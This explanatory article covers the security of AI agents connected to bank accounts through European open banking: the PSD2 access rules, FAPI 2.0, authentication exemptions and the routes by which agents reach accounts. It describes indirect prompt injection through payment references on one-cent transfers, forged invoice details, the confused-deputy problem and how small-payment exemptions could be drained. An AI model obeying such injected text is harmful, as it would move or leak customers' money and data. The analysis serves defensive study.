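# Security of AI agents with access to bank accounts through open banking

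## Open banking, AI agents and prompt injection

Open banking lets an outside firm read a customer's bank account, or start payments from it, once the customer agrees. European Union law requires banks to provide this access. The software that used it was once conventional, such as a budgeting app that sorted purchases into categories or a checkout button that paid a shop by bank transfer. Customers and firms now also connect AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out. A language model works from text, and a bank account's history contains a lot of text that other people wrote. Someone who writes the right text into that history may be able to steer the model and use whatever account access the customer has granted it.

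### The parties, and the two kinds of access

In the 2000s, firms such as Sofort in Germany began to offer online shoppers a way to pay by bank transfer. The shopper typed an online-banking login into the firm's page, and the firm logged in as the shopper. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), the second Payment Services Directive or PSD2, such services assured the shop that the payment was on its way, so it could release the goods, and the shopper needed no card. Other firms collected balances and transactions from several banks into one overview. The EU's earlier payments directive, from 2007, did not cover the payment firms, so no authority necessarily supervised them, and questions of security and liability were unsettled. PSD2 brought both kinds of firm under supervision and gave customers a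 right to use them.

The bank maintains the customer's account. A third-party provider is a licensed firm, other than that bank, that reads the account data or starts payments for the customer. Because Europe has thousands of banks whose interfaces differ in detail, many apps also depend on an aggregator, such as Tink or TrueLayer, which sells app developers a single connection to many banks. The term describes a commercial role, not a legal category. The aggregator often holds the licence as well, in which case the customer's app may not deal with the bank directly.

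The European Union directive PSD2 treats reading account data, which it calls an account information service, separately from making payments. Article 67 gives customers a right to use this service for any payment account accessible online, and the provider needs no contract with the bank. The provider must have the customer's explicit consent, may access only the accounts the customer designates, and may use the data only for the service the customer requested. It still receives balances and a list of transactions with dates, amounts, the names of the other parties and the messages they attached.

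A payment initiation service starts a payment for a customer by sending the bank an order to move a certain amount to a certain payee. Article 66 of the European Union directive gives payers the right to use such a service. The customer normally then approves the order with the bank, and this approval matters a great deal when an agent composes the orders.

Read access to a bank account exposes an AI agent to text written by strangers, while payment access can lead directly to a loss of money. An agent with both could read malicious instructions in that text and make a payment in response.

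This scheme does not mention AI agents. Article 67 requires an account information provider to identify itself to the bank in every session, but does not require it to disclose what kind of software composed the request. A query that a language model decided to make can therefore look the same to the bank as a budgeting app's scheduled daily query.

### What an agent does

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to ordinary software and giving it tools, which are functions it can call, such as "list transactions" or "start a payment". The model writes the name of a tool and the input values, and the software runs the function and returns the result to the model.

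In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) break the cycle into six steps, two of them optional. The agent receives its prompts, meaning the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. It may fetch background material from a database, and it may reason in writing about a plan. The model then generates a tool call, and the software executes it and adds the result to the agent's working text, which they call context memory. The cycle then repeats, with the model working from everything accumulated so far.

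Suppose a customer asks whether they can afford a boiler repair this month. The model calls one tool for the balance and another for the past three months of transactions. It finds that the rent has not gone out yet, may look up the date of the last salary payment, and then answers. Nobody programmed that sequence in advance. The model selected each step based on the previous result, which makes agents useful for loosely worded requests.

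AI agents also differ from older open-banking software in how they process transaction messages. A budgeting app follows fixed code. If a transaction arrives with the message "send 500 euros to this account", the app can only display the message or file it under "other". In an agent, the same message becomes part of the text the model uses to work out what to do next.

Developers at first connected AI agents to services by writing a separate connector for each pairing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, replaces those connectors with a common standard. A service runs an MCP server, which provides a list of tools with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. Any agent that supports MCP can fetch the list and call the tools, so a bank or an aggregator can reach many agents with one server.

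MCP makes it easier to connect many tools to one agent, though access to a bank account still requires permission from the customer and the bank. A user can connect a bank, a mailbox and a web browser in a few minutes. The output of all three enters the same context, so an email can influence what the agent does at the bank. The model also reads the tool descriptions, so the supplier of any one server can supply text to a model that may also have payment tools.

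### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone gets text into a model's input that makes the model act against the wishes of the people it serves. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for a name or an address.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might type instructions into a bank's chatbot to try to make it ignore the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the agent will read while working, such as a web page, an invoice or the message on a bank transfer. The user is then the victim and may never see the instructions. Indirect injection is the greater worry for a customer's own agent, since customers have little reason to trick software that is spending their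 money.

Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on injection attacks up to October 2025, 17 on direct injection and 20 on indirect. In 30 of them the attacker wanted to change what the system did or concluded, and only four were mainly about stealing information. These numbers reflect what researchers chose to study, not how often criminals do either, but hijacked actions are more alarming than stolen information when an agent can make payments.

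A model cannot reliably tell instructions from data because it takes in the developer's rules, the user's request and the output of every tool as a single sequence. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are themselves input, and the model has only learned in training to give them weight. No mechanism stops text in the data portion from affecting the choice of the next action. Wang and colleagues describe this as a lack of privilege isolation, meaning that text from sources with very different levels of trust sits side by side, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text. They trace the effect to attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier piece of text should count towards the next word. Injected text sometimes receives more weight than the developer's instructions.

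Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Programmers fixed it by sending the command with placeholders and supplying the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent protection. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in tool output, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out.

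An agent cannot ignore everything in a tool's output that bears on its actions, because many legitimate tasks require acting on that output. If a customer says "pay the plumber's invoice", the amount and the account number have to come from the invoice. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and argue that existing tests mostly leave them out, which makes defences that discard outside text look more effective than they are. A forged invoice can give a different account number without containing any instruction to the model. This trick has fooled human bookkeepers for decades, and a filter looking for suspicious commands would miss it.

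### Why bank accounts are a special case

AI agents read a lot of text written by strangers, especially in email. Bank accounts differ from other sources in how a stranger's text reaches the agent and in what happens afterwards.

Anyone who knows a person's account number can write into that person's transaction history by sending a transfer. A euro transfer can be as small as one cent, and the payer can attach a payment reference, a free-text message of up to 140 characters that the recipient sees. Account numbers are not secret, because landlords, freelancers, charities and sports clubs have to share them to get paid. The recipient cannot refuse the transfer beforehand or delete it from the history later. People have already used transfers to send messages unrelated to payment. In 2020 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reported that, within three months, more than 8,000 of its customers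 had received repeated small deposits, often under a dollar, with potentially abusive messages in the description field.

A payment reference also seems more trustworthy than an email. Mail programs filter spam, and most people (and some models) are somewhat suspicious of unexpected messages. The transaction list, however, comes from the bank over an authenticated connection and records real transfers. The amount, the date and the fact of the transfer deserve trust, but the reference doesn't, because the bank merely passes on what the payer typed. The model nevertheless receives all of this information in the same record.

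The attacker has to send the cent from an account, which normally has an identified owner. That should deter casual pranksters, but it will do less against organised fraudsters, who routinely use bought or hijacked accounts.

Instant transfers make an agent's mistaken payments harder to reverse. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer these transfers, which arrive within ten seconds at any hour of any day. A customer whose agent has paid the wrong person can ask the bank to request the money back, but by then the recipient may have moved it, and the recipient's bank cannot always return it without the recipient's agreement. Most other mistakes an agent makes are easier to undo. For example, a developer can restore deleted code from a backup, and a user can cancel a wrongly booked meeting.

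A payee check took effect the same month. Euro-area banks must compare the name the payer enters with the account number before sending a euro transfer, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). This catches typing errors and clumsy fraud, but it does little against an injected instruction that supplies both the account number and its owner's real name, because the two match.

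### The law as of December 2026

PSD2 still applies, but a directive (PSD3) and a regulation (the Payment Services Regulation, or PSR) will replace it. According to *PSD3 and PSR published*, a briefing on the agreed texts by the law firm Matheson, PSD3 will cover the authorisation and supervision of firms, and member states will have to write it into national law. The PSR will apply directly across the EU. It matters more for the security of agents because it contains the rules on open banking, fraud prevention and the execution of payments.

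The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted both texts on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, as the payments specialist Berryman reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). In early November Parliament's second reading, the signature and publication in the Official Journal were all still to come. Parliament has since taken one more step: its Economic and Monetary Affairs Committee approved the PSR on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief found a final plenary vote listed for 14 December. (The same article dates the Council's adoption to 5 November. The voting results that Berryman cites point to October, as does a wire report from the day itself.)

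Even approval on 14 December would not change the rules immediately. According to Radiocor's wire report *Ue*, member states would have 21 months to transpose the directive, and the regulation's measures would take effect 18 to 21 months after publication. The Portugal Brief puts the start at 21 months after entry into force, and later for extending the name check to all credit transfers. On either timeline, PSD2's rules on account access will continue to apply until at least the middle of 2028.

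Open banking in the United Kingdom is based on the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which implemented PSD2 in British law before Brexit, and on a 2017 competition order that required the nine largest banks to build a common interface. In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their account data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule on this right in 2024, but in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it.

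## How a customer's consent becomes access to an account

PSD2 lets a customer connect a third-party provider's app to a bank account without giving the app a password. The bank instead issues an access token, a digital key that the provider sends with every request. Each token has a scope, which lists the data and actions it permits, and the bank can cancel the token without changing the customer's login.

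The legal rules for this process are technical standards in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2018), which have applied since September 2019. They leave the choice of protocol largely to the banks, which must follow standards from an international or European standardisation body. Many banks use OAuth 2.0, a general internet standard that lets a person authorise one online service to use another. *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025) sets out a stricter version of OAuth that was first developed for finance. The steps below follow FAPI 2.0, which became final only in February 2025, so a bank with an older interface may do some of them differently.

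### Reading an account

Suppose a customer installs an agent that answers questions about spending, and the firm behind it is licensed to provide account information services. The customer picks a bank from a list in the app and agrees to let the firm read the account. This is the explicit consent that PSD2 requires, and the firm collects it before the bank is involved.

The provider's server then contacts the bank's server and proves which firm it belongs to. Article 34 of the European Commission's standards requires a qualified certificate for this, a digital identity document that a supervised issuer grants under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification. The certificate contains the firm's authorisation number, the name of the authority that registered it and the roles it may perform, such as account information or payment initiation. The bank can therefore reject an unlicensed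 firm, or one that tries to start a payment when it is licensed only to read account data. If an aggregator holds the licence, the certificate names the aggregator, and the bank may never learn whose agent prompted the request.

Next the provider tells the bank what it wants to read and where to send the customer afterwards. Under FAPI 2.0 this message, a pushed authorisation request, goes directly from server to server, so nobody can alter it in the customer's browser. The bank stores the request and returns a reference that expires in under ten minutes. The provider then redirects the customer to the bank's website or app, passing only that reference and its own identifier.

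The bank now checks the customer's identity through strong customer authentication, which requires at least two independent elements from different categories: something the customer knows (a PIN), has (a phone) or is (a fingerprint). After no more than five consecutive failed attempts, the bank must block further tries temporarily or permanently. The redirect keeps these login details away from the provider, but the law does not require one. Article 32 lists "imposing redirection" among the possible obstacles to third-party services. Some interfaces let the details pass through the provider, whose staff must not be able to read them.

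After logging in, the customer chooses which accounts to share, unless the app has already asked. The bank limits the permission to those accounts, and Article 36 separately requires the provider to have its own mechanisms to prevent access to any others. The bank can do little to question the customer's decision, because additional checks of consent may also count as an obstacle under Article 32. How well customers understand these screens is a separate and large problem.

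The bank then sends the customer's browser back to the provider with an authorisation code, which shows that the customer approved this particular request. The code could leak because it travels through a browser, so Fett and colleagues limit it to a single use within 60 seconds and make it useless on its own. At the start, the provider generated a random secret and sent the bank only a hash of it, a value from which nobody can work out the secret. To redeem the code, the provider must present the secret and prove its identity again. The bank hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash it received at the start.

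If they match, the bank issues the access token, often with a refresh token that the provider can later exchange for new access tokens. The provider can then request data, such as the past three months of transactions. The bank's data server checks that the token is genuine, has not expired or been revoked, and has a scope that covers the request. It also checks that the sender is the firm to which the bank issued the token.

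The server then returns the same information the customer would see in online banking, including payment references but not sensitive payment data such as login credentials.

The redirect still has one weakness. An attacker can start the process in their own browser with a legitimate app, copy the link to the bank and send it to a victim by email or QR code. The victim sees the bank's real website, logs in and approves. If the attacker can also intercept the bank's reply in the victim's browser, the app will give the attacker access to the victim's account. Fett and colleagues call this browser swapping and concede that no redirect-based protocol can completely prevent it once the reply leaks, so their profile concentrates on keeping the reply confidential.

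### How long access lasts, and how often the provider may use it

Under Article 10a of the European Commission's standards, the bank must ask for strong customer authentication the first time a provider reads the account, and again once more than 180 days have passed since the last authentication. In between, the bank must not ask for it if the provider reads only balances and the past 90 days of transactions. An agent that a customer connects on 1 January can keep reading this data until about the end of June without further action by the customer.

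These rules used to be tighter. FIN's *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (2022), a legal news notice, reports that the interval between authentications grew from 90 days to 180 and that banks must now skip authentication when a third party reads the account. The European Banking Authority (EBA), answering a question about the rules, says that this exemption is mandatory when the customer uses an account information service but optional when the customer looks at the account directly. The mandatory exemption was meant to stop banks from discouraging users of competing services with repeated logins. That was reasonable for a conventional budgeting app, but for an agent it means up to six months in which the bank never asks the customer whether the connection should continue.

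The United Kingdom made its own change earlier, and British customers now reconfirm their consent with the provider every 90 days instead of logging in at the bank. The new rule came into force on 26 March 2022, and the regulator hoped for widespread adoption by that September, according to Open Banking UK's *New SCA (Art 10A and Art 36(6)) changes*.

An EU bank can still demand authentication early, but only if it has "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" to suspect unauthorised or fraudulent access. It must be able to justify the decision to its supervisor. Such evidence will be hard to find when a deceived agent sends well-formed requests through a licensed provider.

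The 90-day limit on transactions also protects less than it might appear to. A stranger's payment reference stays inside the permitted window for 90 days, so an agent that fetches the whole window every morning will read the same text about 90 times.

Article 36 limits how often a provider may read account data. The provider may call the bank whenever the customer is actively requesting the information. Otherwise it may call at most four times in 24 hours, unless the bank and the provider agree on more and the customer consents. The rule suited apps that refreshed their data overnight, but it is not obvious how it applies to agents. A customer who asks one question is presumably requesting the data, even if the agent makes a dozen calls to answer it. The four-call limit should apply when the agent checks the account on its own schedule because of an instruction from last month.

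The bank depends largely on the provider to tell it whether the customer started a request. In the Berlin Group's interface standard, which many European banks follow, the provider does this by including the customer's internet address only in requests the customer started. Four calls are plenty for an attacker, since a single call can return the full 90 days.

These numbers may change under the PSR. According to *Impact of PSD3* (2026), a briefing on the agreed text by the law firm Clifford Chance, the EBA must review and update the technical standards. The PSR will also require every bank to build a dedicated interface for third-party providers. Banks can currently give them access through a modified version of the customer's online banking instead.

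### Starting a payment

A payment begins the same way but ends with an order to move money. If the customer tells an agent to pay a plumber 240 euros, the agent fills in the amount and the plumber's name and account number, then passes them to a provider licensed to initiate payments. The provider identifies itself to the bank with its certificate, which must list payment initiation as a role, and sends the order. Article 36 requires the provider to supply the same information the bank would ask of a customer paying directly.

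As before, the customer goes to the bank and authenticates. This time the bank must also apply dynamic linking, for which Article 5 of the European Commission's standards sets four requirements. The bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee. The authentication must produce a code specific to both. The bank must accept the code only for the payment the customer agreed to, and any change to the amount or payee must make the code invalid. The bank must also protect what the customer sees on the screen from tampering throughout the process.

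This authentication code proves that the customer approved a payment of 240 euros to the plumber, and the bank accepts it only once. The separate authorisation code, which travels through the browser, lets the provider collect a token. Depending on the bank's interface, the provider uses the token to submit the order or follow its progress. The bank then carries out the transfer and immediately gives the provider the same confirmation it would give the customer.

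Dynamic linking was a response to malware that waited until a customer had approved a payment and then changed the destination. It works well against that attack, and equally well against an agent that tries to change a payment after approval, but it doesn't help if the agent had the wrong account number from the start. If the number came from a forged invoice, the bank will display the forger's details, link the authentication code to them and protect them from changes. Only a customer who reads the screen and knows what it should show can catch the mistake.

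Batch payments weaken the link somewhat. When a customer approves several payments at once, the code is specific to the total amount and the listed payees, but Article 5 does not require it to cover how much each payee receives. A small business whose agent prepares payments for 30 invoices would approve one total and one list of payees. If the agent overpaid one genuine supplier and underpaid another by the same amount, neither the total nor the list would change.

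### Payments that skip authentication

Banks may waive strong customer authentication for some payments, and dynamic linking then falls away too. The waivers are optional, unlike the one for reading, so a bank can insist on authentication for every payment an outside provider starts. The European Commission's standards set these conditions for the exemptions most relevant to transfers:

| Exemption | Condition | Maximum per payment |
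|---|---|---|
| Trusted payee (Article 13) | The payee is on a list the customer has created at the bank | None |
| Recurring payment (Article 14) | Same amount and same payee as in a series the customer has authenticated | The fixed amount |
| Own accounts (Article 15) | The same person or firm holds both accounts at the same bank | None |
| Small amount (Article 16) | Since the last authentication, earlier remote payments total no more than €100, or number no more than five | €30 |
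| Corporate process (Article 17) | Companies only, through dedicated systems that supervisors accept as equally secure | None |
| Low risk (Article 18) | The bank's fraud rate is low enough and its live checks find no warning sign | €100, €250 or €500 |

The trusted-payee exemption has no maximum payment amount, but the customer must authenticate to add or change a payee on the list. An attacker would therefore need to be on the list already or persuade the customer to approve the addition. A deceived agent could send any payee on the list as much as the account and the bank's own limits allow. This could harm a customer even without an attacker, for example if an agent pays a genuine landlord five times.

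Small payments are easier to exploit because the payee can be anyone. The bank may limit payments made without authentication by either their total value or their number. If it limits the number, five transfers of 30 euros, or 150 euros in total, can leave the account without the customer seeing any of them. The count restarts whenever the customer authenticates, so an attacker who waits could take more. The loss to one household is modest, but the total would be large if the same injected text worked on thousands of agents.

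Under the low-risk exemption, the largest transfer a bank may exempt depends on its fraud rate. The bank calculates this rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent or unauthorised remote transfers by the value of all its remote transfers over a rolling 90 days. If the rate is 0.015 per cent or less, which is 15 cents in every 1,000 euros, the bank may exempt transfers of up to 100 euros. The rate must be no higher than 0.01 per cent for transfers of up to 250 euros, and 0.005 per cent for transfers of up to 500 euros. A bank that exceeds the maximum rate for one of these bands for two consecutive quarters must stop using the exemption in that band.

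Each exempt payment must also pass a real-time check, in which the bank looks for abnormal spending, unusual information about the payer's device or software, malware, a known type of fraud, an abnormal payer location and a high-risk payee location. Agents may make some of these signals less informative. When a provider's server sends every order, the bank learns less about the customer's device, and an agent that pays bills at three in the morning may be working normally. Spending history still helps, because a first payment to an unknown account looks unusual whatever software created it.

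Companies often send payments through dedicated systems with their own controls, and an accounts department is an obvious place to use an agent. The corporate exemption in Article 17 sets no limit on the amount of these payments. Instead, supervisors must judge whether the process as a whole is as secure as PSD2 requires, and a secure process may no longer be secure if a language model replaces the clerk who starts the payments.

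### What FAPI 2.0 adds to OAuth

Basic OAuth commonly uses bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. A thief who copies one from a badly protected log file can read the account until the token expires. The FAPI 2.0 Security Profile (Fett et al.) forbids banks to issue such tokens. Instead, each token works only for the firm that received it, and the firm must prove that it holds a private key whenever it uses the token.

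The bank can link an access token to the provider in two ways, both of which make a copied token useless without the provider's private key. With mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. The bank links the token to the provider's certificate and rejects it on a connection that uses any other. With DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", the provider signs a small proof for each request with its private key, and the bank checks the signature against the key it has linked to the token.

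DPoP's signed proof does not cover the body of a payment request, which usually contains the amount and the destination account. An attacker who could read requests arriving at the bank's data server might reuse a proof with a different account number. Authlete (2026), a software company whose staff co-wrote the profile, lists this kind of attacker among the threats FAPI 2.0 considers. Fett and colleagues regard such an attacker as unusually powerful and leave the countermeasures optional. A bank can refuse repeated proofs, make each proof expire quickly, use mutual TLS or require the provider to sign the whole request.

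Signed requests are an addition to the basic FAPI 2.0 profile. *The State of FAPI 2.0*, by the software vendor Curity, explains that signing belongs to a separate profile called Message Signing, and connects it with non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message. Members of the OpenID Foundation approved the final version of this profile in September 2025 by 87 votes to none, with 20 abstentions, according to the foundation's *FAPI 2.0 Message Signing Final Specification Approved* (2025). A signature gives the bank good evidence that a particular firm sent an order and that nobody changed it on the way.

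FAPI 2.0 also removes some of OAuth's weaker options. It bans the variant in which a customer types a bank password into the app and the app exchanges it for a token. It excludes software that cannot keep a key secret, because the working group knows of no way to secure such software to the same degree. It recommends access tokens that last minutes or hours where the underlying permission lasts days or weeks. The provider renews them with the refresh token, without involving the customer. FAPI 2.0 also advises providers to request no more access than they need, although how narrowly they can limit it depends on the bank.

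Researchers have proved mathematically that the profile meets its security goals against a defined set of attackers, which is stronger assurance than most internet software has. These attackers intercept, read, replay or forge messages, or run dishonest websites and servers. The proof does not cover someone who sends a one-cent transfer with instructions for an AI agent in the payment reference, because the bank itself delivers that text to the right recipient over a properly encrypted connection.

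### The confused deputy

If such a reference causes an agent to gather the customer's salary, rent and medical payments and email them to a stranger, the bank receives a request for 90 days of transactions. The bank has no grounds to refuse it, because the certificate is valid, the token is current, the key matches and the scope covers the data. The request may be identical to the one the agent would send if the customer had asked whether they could afford a boiler repair.

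The bank's records will not reveal whether a request came from the customer's instructions or from an attacker who deceived the agent. Article 29 of the European Commission's standards requires a unique identifier for each session, synchronised timestamps and detailed logs, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. The logs show which firm called, when, and what it requested, but not the reason. A bank could ask for one, but the agent would have to supply it, and a deceived agent might mistakenly report the attacker's reason as the customer's.

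Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

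The compiler had one kind of authority from the user who ran it and another from the company, and, as Hardy put it, "It has no way to keep them apart." It used the company's authority to carry out the user's request, although nobody had broken into anything.

Hardy rejected the idea of having the compiler check file names, because banning the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare then added a command that let a program specify whose authority it was using, but some programs needed more than two kinds of authority.

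An agent with a bank connection is the same type of deputy. The customer supplies the authority through the token, and a stranger can supply the text that determines how the agent uses it. The agent is, if anything, in a worse position than Tymshare's compiler, which received the file name in a separate field, because a language model receives the customer's request and the stranger's text in a single sequence. Holder-bound tokens do not help, because the rightful holder uses the token on the attacker's behalf and the attacker never needs to take it.

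Hardy proposed using a capability, a reference that both identifies a particular thing and gives permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would write to that file without using its wider permissions. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the code-security company Semgrep, recommends the same approach for AI agents.

Dynamic linking already resembles a capability because the customer approves one payee and one amount, and the approval authorises only that payment. A read token is much broader, since it covers every transaction in the designated accounts for months and is not tied to any particular question. Even for payments, the resemblance is incomplete because the user chooses the file in Hardy's design, whereas an agent's model may have chosen the payee before the customer sees the bank's approval screen.

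## The routes by which agents reach bank accounts

Agents reach bank accounts by four routes. A bank can build its own assistant. A licensed app can let an agent use its existing connection to the bank. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can connect through an aggregator or an MCP server. A customer can also give an agent their online-banking password. The routes differ mainly in who holds the credentials for the account, which determines which of PSD2's protections still apply when the agent makes a mistake.

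| Route | Who holds the key | Who needs an EU licence | What the bank sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's own assistant | The bank | The bank, which already has one | The conversation and every action |
| Agent inside a licensed app | The app's firm or its aggregator | The firm that holds the key | Requests from that firm, with no sign of an agent |
| General assistant through an aggregator or MCP server | The aggregator, often with further keys down the chain | Whichever firm provides the reading or payment service | Requests from the aggregator |
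| Agent with the customer's password | The agent | Any firm that offers this as a service; possibly nobody if customers run the software themselves | What looks like the customer logging in |

### The bank's own assistant

A bank's own assistant needs no access token, because no outside firm is involved. The bank sees the customer's question, the model's tool calls and the results, so it could check whether a payment matches what the customer asked for. It also knows which field of a transaction record the payer filled in, and could remove or label that field before the model reads it.

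Open banking's limits on third parties, such as designated accounts and certified roles, don't apply to a bank's own assistant. The bank decides what the assistant can see and do, so a customer who wants it to read account data but not make payments depends on the bank to offer that setting. The usual authentication rules for payments still apply. A stranger's one-cent transfer can reach this assistant as easily as it can reach any other.

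The bank may also rent the model from an AI company. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires payment firms to vet such suppliers and include certain minimum terms in their contracts.

### An agent inside a licensed app

An app's developers can replace ordinary code with an agent without changing anything at the bank. One example comes from *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026), by the Financial Data Exchange (FDX), the industry body behind the main North American standard for sharing account data. A company that sorts customers' expenses into categories used to run a script that fetched transactions every night. It now runs an agent that decides which accounts to query, how far back to look and what to do about errors. The agent uses the credentials the bank issued for the script, so the bank sees the same caller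 as before.

If an app in the EU switched from fixed code to an agent, the legal protections would all remain in place: the certificate, the scope, the 180-day interval and the limit of four unprompted calls a day. The customer would lose the safety of fixed code, however, and may not notice the change. Someone who connected a conventional budgeting app in January could have an agent reading the account by March under the same consent.

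Rocket Money, an American app that tracks spending and cancels subscriptions, has built an assistant called Rowan on Anthropic's Claude model. Customers reach it by text message, according to Anthropic's *Rocket Money on building agents that fix their own code*. Rocket Money operates in the United States, so it needs no PSD2 licence, but a European budgeting app could add an agent in much the same way.

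### A general assistant connected through an aggregator

The largest AI companies now offer bank connections, so far mostly for reading account data. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* describes a feature that shows spending, bills, subscriptions and investments to users in the United States, including those on the free plan. Users connect their accounts through Plaid, an American aggregator linked to more than 12,000 financial institutions. The feature cannot move money, pay bills, make trades or change account settings. ChatGPT also cannot see full account numbers, according to American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*.

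Anthropic followed in November 2026 with Claude Personal Finance, a test version for paying subscribers in the United States. It also uses Plaid and is read-only (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*). Claude can see balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions. Two years is about eight times Europe's 90-day window, so a stranger's payment reference would stay visible to Claude for much longer.

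Perplexity, an AI search company, also uses Plaid to connect its Computer tool to checking, savings, credit card and loan accounts, according to EMARKETER's *Perplexity expands sources of personal financial data for AI analysis*. Keverenge notes that Google's Gemini analyses spending through Google Wallet instead.

In a typical connection through Plaid, the bank issues a token to Plaid, which gives the AI company a separate key to the data. A read-only limit on the token or key is a much stronger safeguard than an instruction telling the model not to make payments, because a deceived model could disregard the instruction but could not make payments with read-only access.

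The AI company does not normally receive the customer's bank password, but Plaid sometimes does. OpenAI tells customers who have trouble logging in that Plaid may treat passwords as case-sensitive even if the bank does not. This warning would be relevant only if some customers still type their bank password into Plaid's form instead of the bank's own page.

ChatGPT can also spend money through separate features. *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) reports on a new Wallet that lets ChatGPT's agents make purchases for the user. According to OpenAI's help page, some third-party plugins also support financial transactions, with their own account connections and confirmations. The read-only promise therefore covers Finances but not everything else a user can connect to ChatGPT. ChatGPT can also use data from Finances in an ordinary conversation when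 a question calls for it. If a payment plugin is active in that conversation, the model could have both bank data and a way to spend money in the same context, even though neither connection provides both.

Companies can also use an aggregator to connect their own agents to customers' bank accounts. Sierra, which supplies customer-service agents to businesses, has built a connection with Plaid that lets an agent ask for access to a customer's account during a conversation, for example about refinancing a loan (PYMNTS, *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts*, 2026). Customers who agree give access to the business's agent rather than one of their own.

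General assistants weaken the protection that comes from an app having a fixed purpose. A budgeting app needs transactions, so its developer can request a scope limited to them. FDX observes that an assistant's purpose emerges from the customer's questions, so the same connection may be used first for budgeting and later for comparing mortgages. Nobody can know in advance the minimum data the assistant will need, and developers have an incentive to request broad access.

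### A general assistant connected through an MCP server

A customer can also connect an assistant to an MCP server run by another company, which may depend on an aggregator. This adds another firm with access to the customer's data. Truthifi, which connects Claude to accounts at banks such as Chase, describes its access as read-only at the token level. Customers cancel this access through Truthifi's own dashboard.

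Other connectors offer more than read access. Era, the first personal finance service in Claude's directory of connectors, promised in its May 2026 launch announcement to turn customers' goals into "automated actions" (Financial IT, *Era Becomes the First Personal Finance Connector in Anthropic's Claude Directory*, 2026). Era also advertises links to banks in more than 40 countries, whereas Claude's built-in feature covers only American banks. A customer outside the United States who wants to ask Claude about a bank account may therefore use an MCP server.

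The assistant's operator takes less responsibility for these connections. Anthropic warns users that it does not control which tools a connector's developer provides, and cannot verify that the tools will work as intended or stay the same. A connector that only reads transactions could later gain a payment tool without the user realising, although the key would still have to permit payments.

Claude can ask the user for permission before it calls a connector's tool, which gives the user a chance to notice something odd. Fintable, another finance connector, recommends that users switch its read-only tools to "Always allow" for convenience. Few people want to approve every balance check, but this setting removes the last human review before a stranger's payment reference enters the conversation.

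### An agent with the customer's password

Credential sharing needs no cooperation from the bank or an aggregator. The customer gives an agent the online-banking username and password, and the agent uses the bank's website as the customer would. Firms such as Sofort used a similar method before PSD2, but their software followed a fixed script. An agent can navigate pages it has never seen, so this method works at almost any bank.

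An agent that logs in with the customer's password bypasses almost every protection in the open-banking system. It has no certificate, no scope and no limit on its number of calls, and it can try anything the customer could do on the website. The customer can cancel its access only by changing the password. The bank may see only an ordinary login.

Strong customer authentication still helps in Europe, because a password alone is normally not enough to log in for the first time or make a payment. That protection fails if the agent can also control the customer's phone or read the codes sent to it, because the agent can then supply both the password and the second factor without the customer.

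In Europe, a commercial service that reads accounts cannot lawfully pose as the customer, because PSD2 requires it to identify itself to the bank. The position is less clear when customers run the agent on their own computers. FDX points out that there may then be no organisation to hold accountable if the agent exceeds its instructions, and the customer may be solely responsible for what the agent does.

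### The three roles in the FDX brief

FDX classifies agents by what they do with account access rather than by who operates them. An *API client* decides which requests to send using an authorised firm's credentials. This category includes agents inside licensed apps and most general assistants connected through an aggregator or an MCP server. A *credential-based access client* logs in with the customer's password.

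A *consent manager* is an agent that manages the customer's permissions. It can set up connections, cancel them or renew them without asking. Any of the operators above could offer one, as a feature of a budgeting app, a separate AI service or an assistant on the customer's phone.

The bank's own assistant does not clearly fit any of these roles, because the brief covers data that moves from a bank to someone else. FDX mentions agents embedded in banking apps only briefly, as an example of agents that work under existing agreements.

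One agent can combine roles in a single session. An assistant that has the customer's bank password could log in at the bank's consent page and approve a budgeting app's request. The bank would record an authenticated customer granting access to a certified firm, even though no human had seen the screen. FDX also treats payments as a change that increases the risk in every role, not as a separate role.

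The brief is a discussion document and sets no rules. FDX surveyed other organisations' work and found that, as of March 2026, no outside body had written technical standards specifically for agents that read customers' financial data through bank interfaces.

### The third hop

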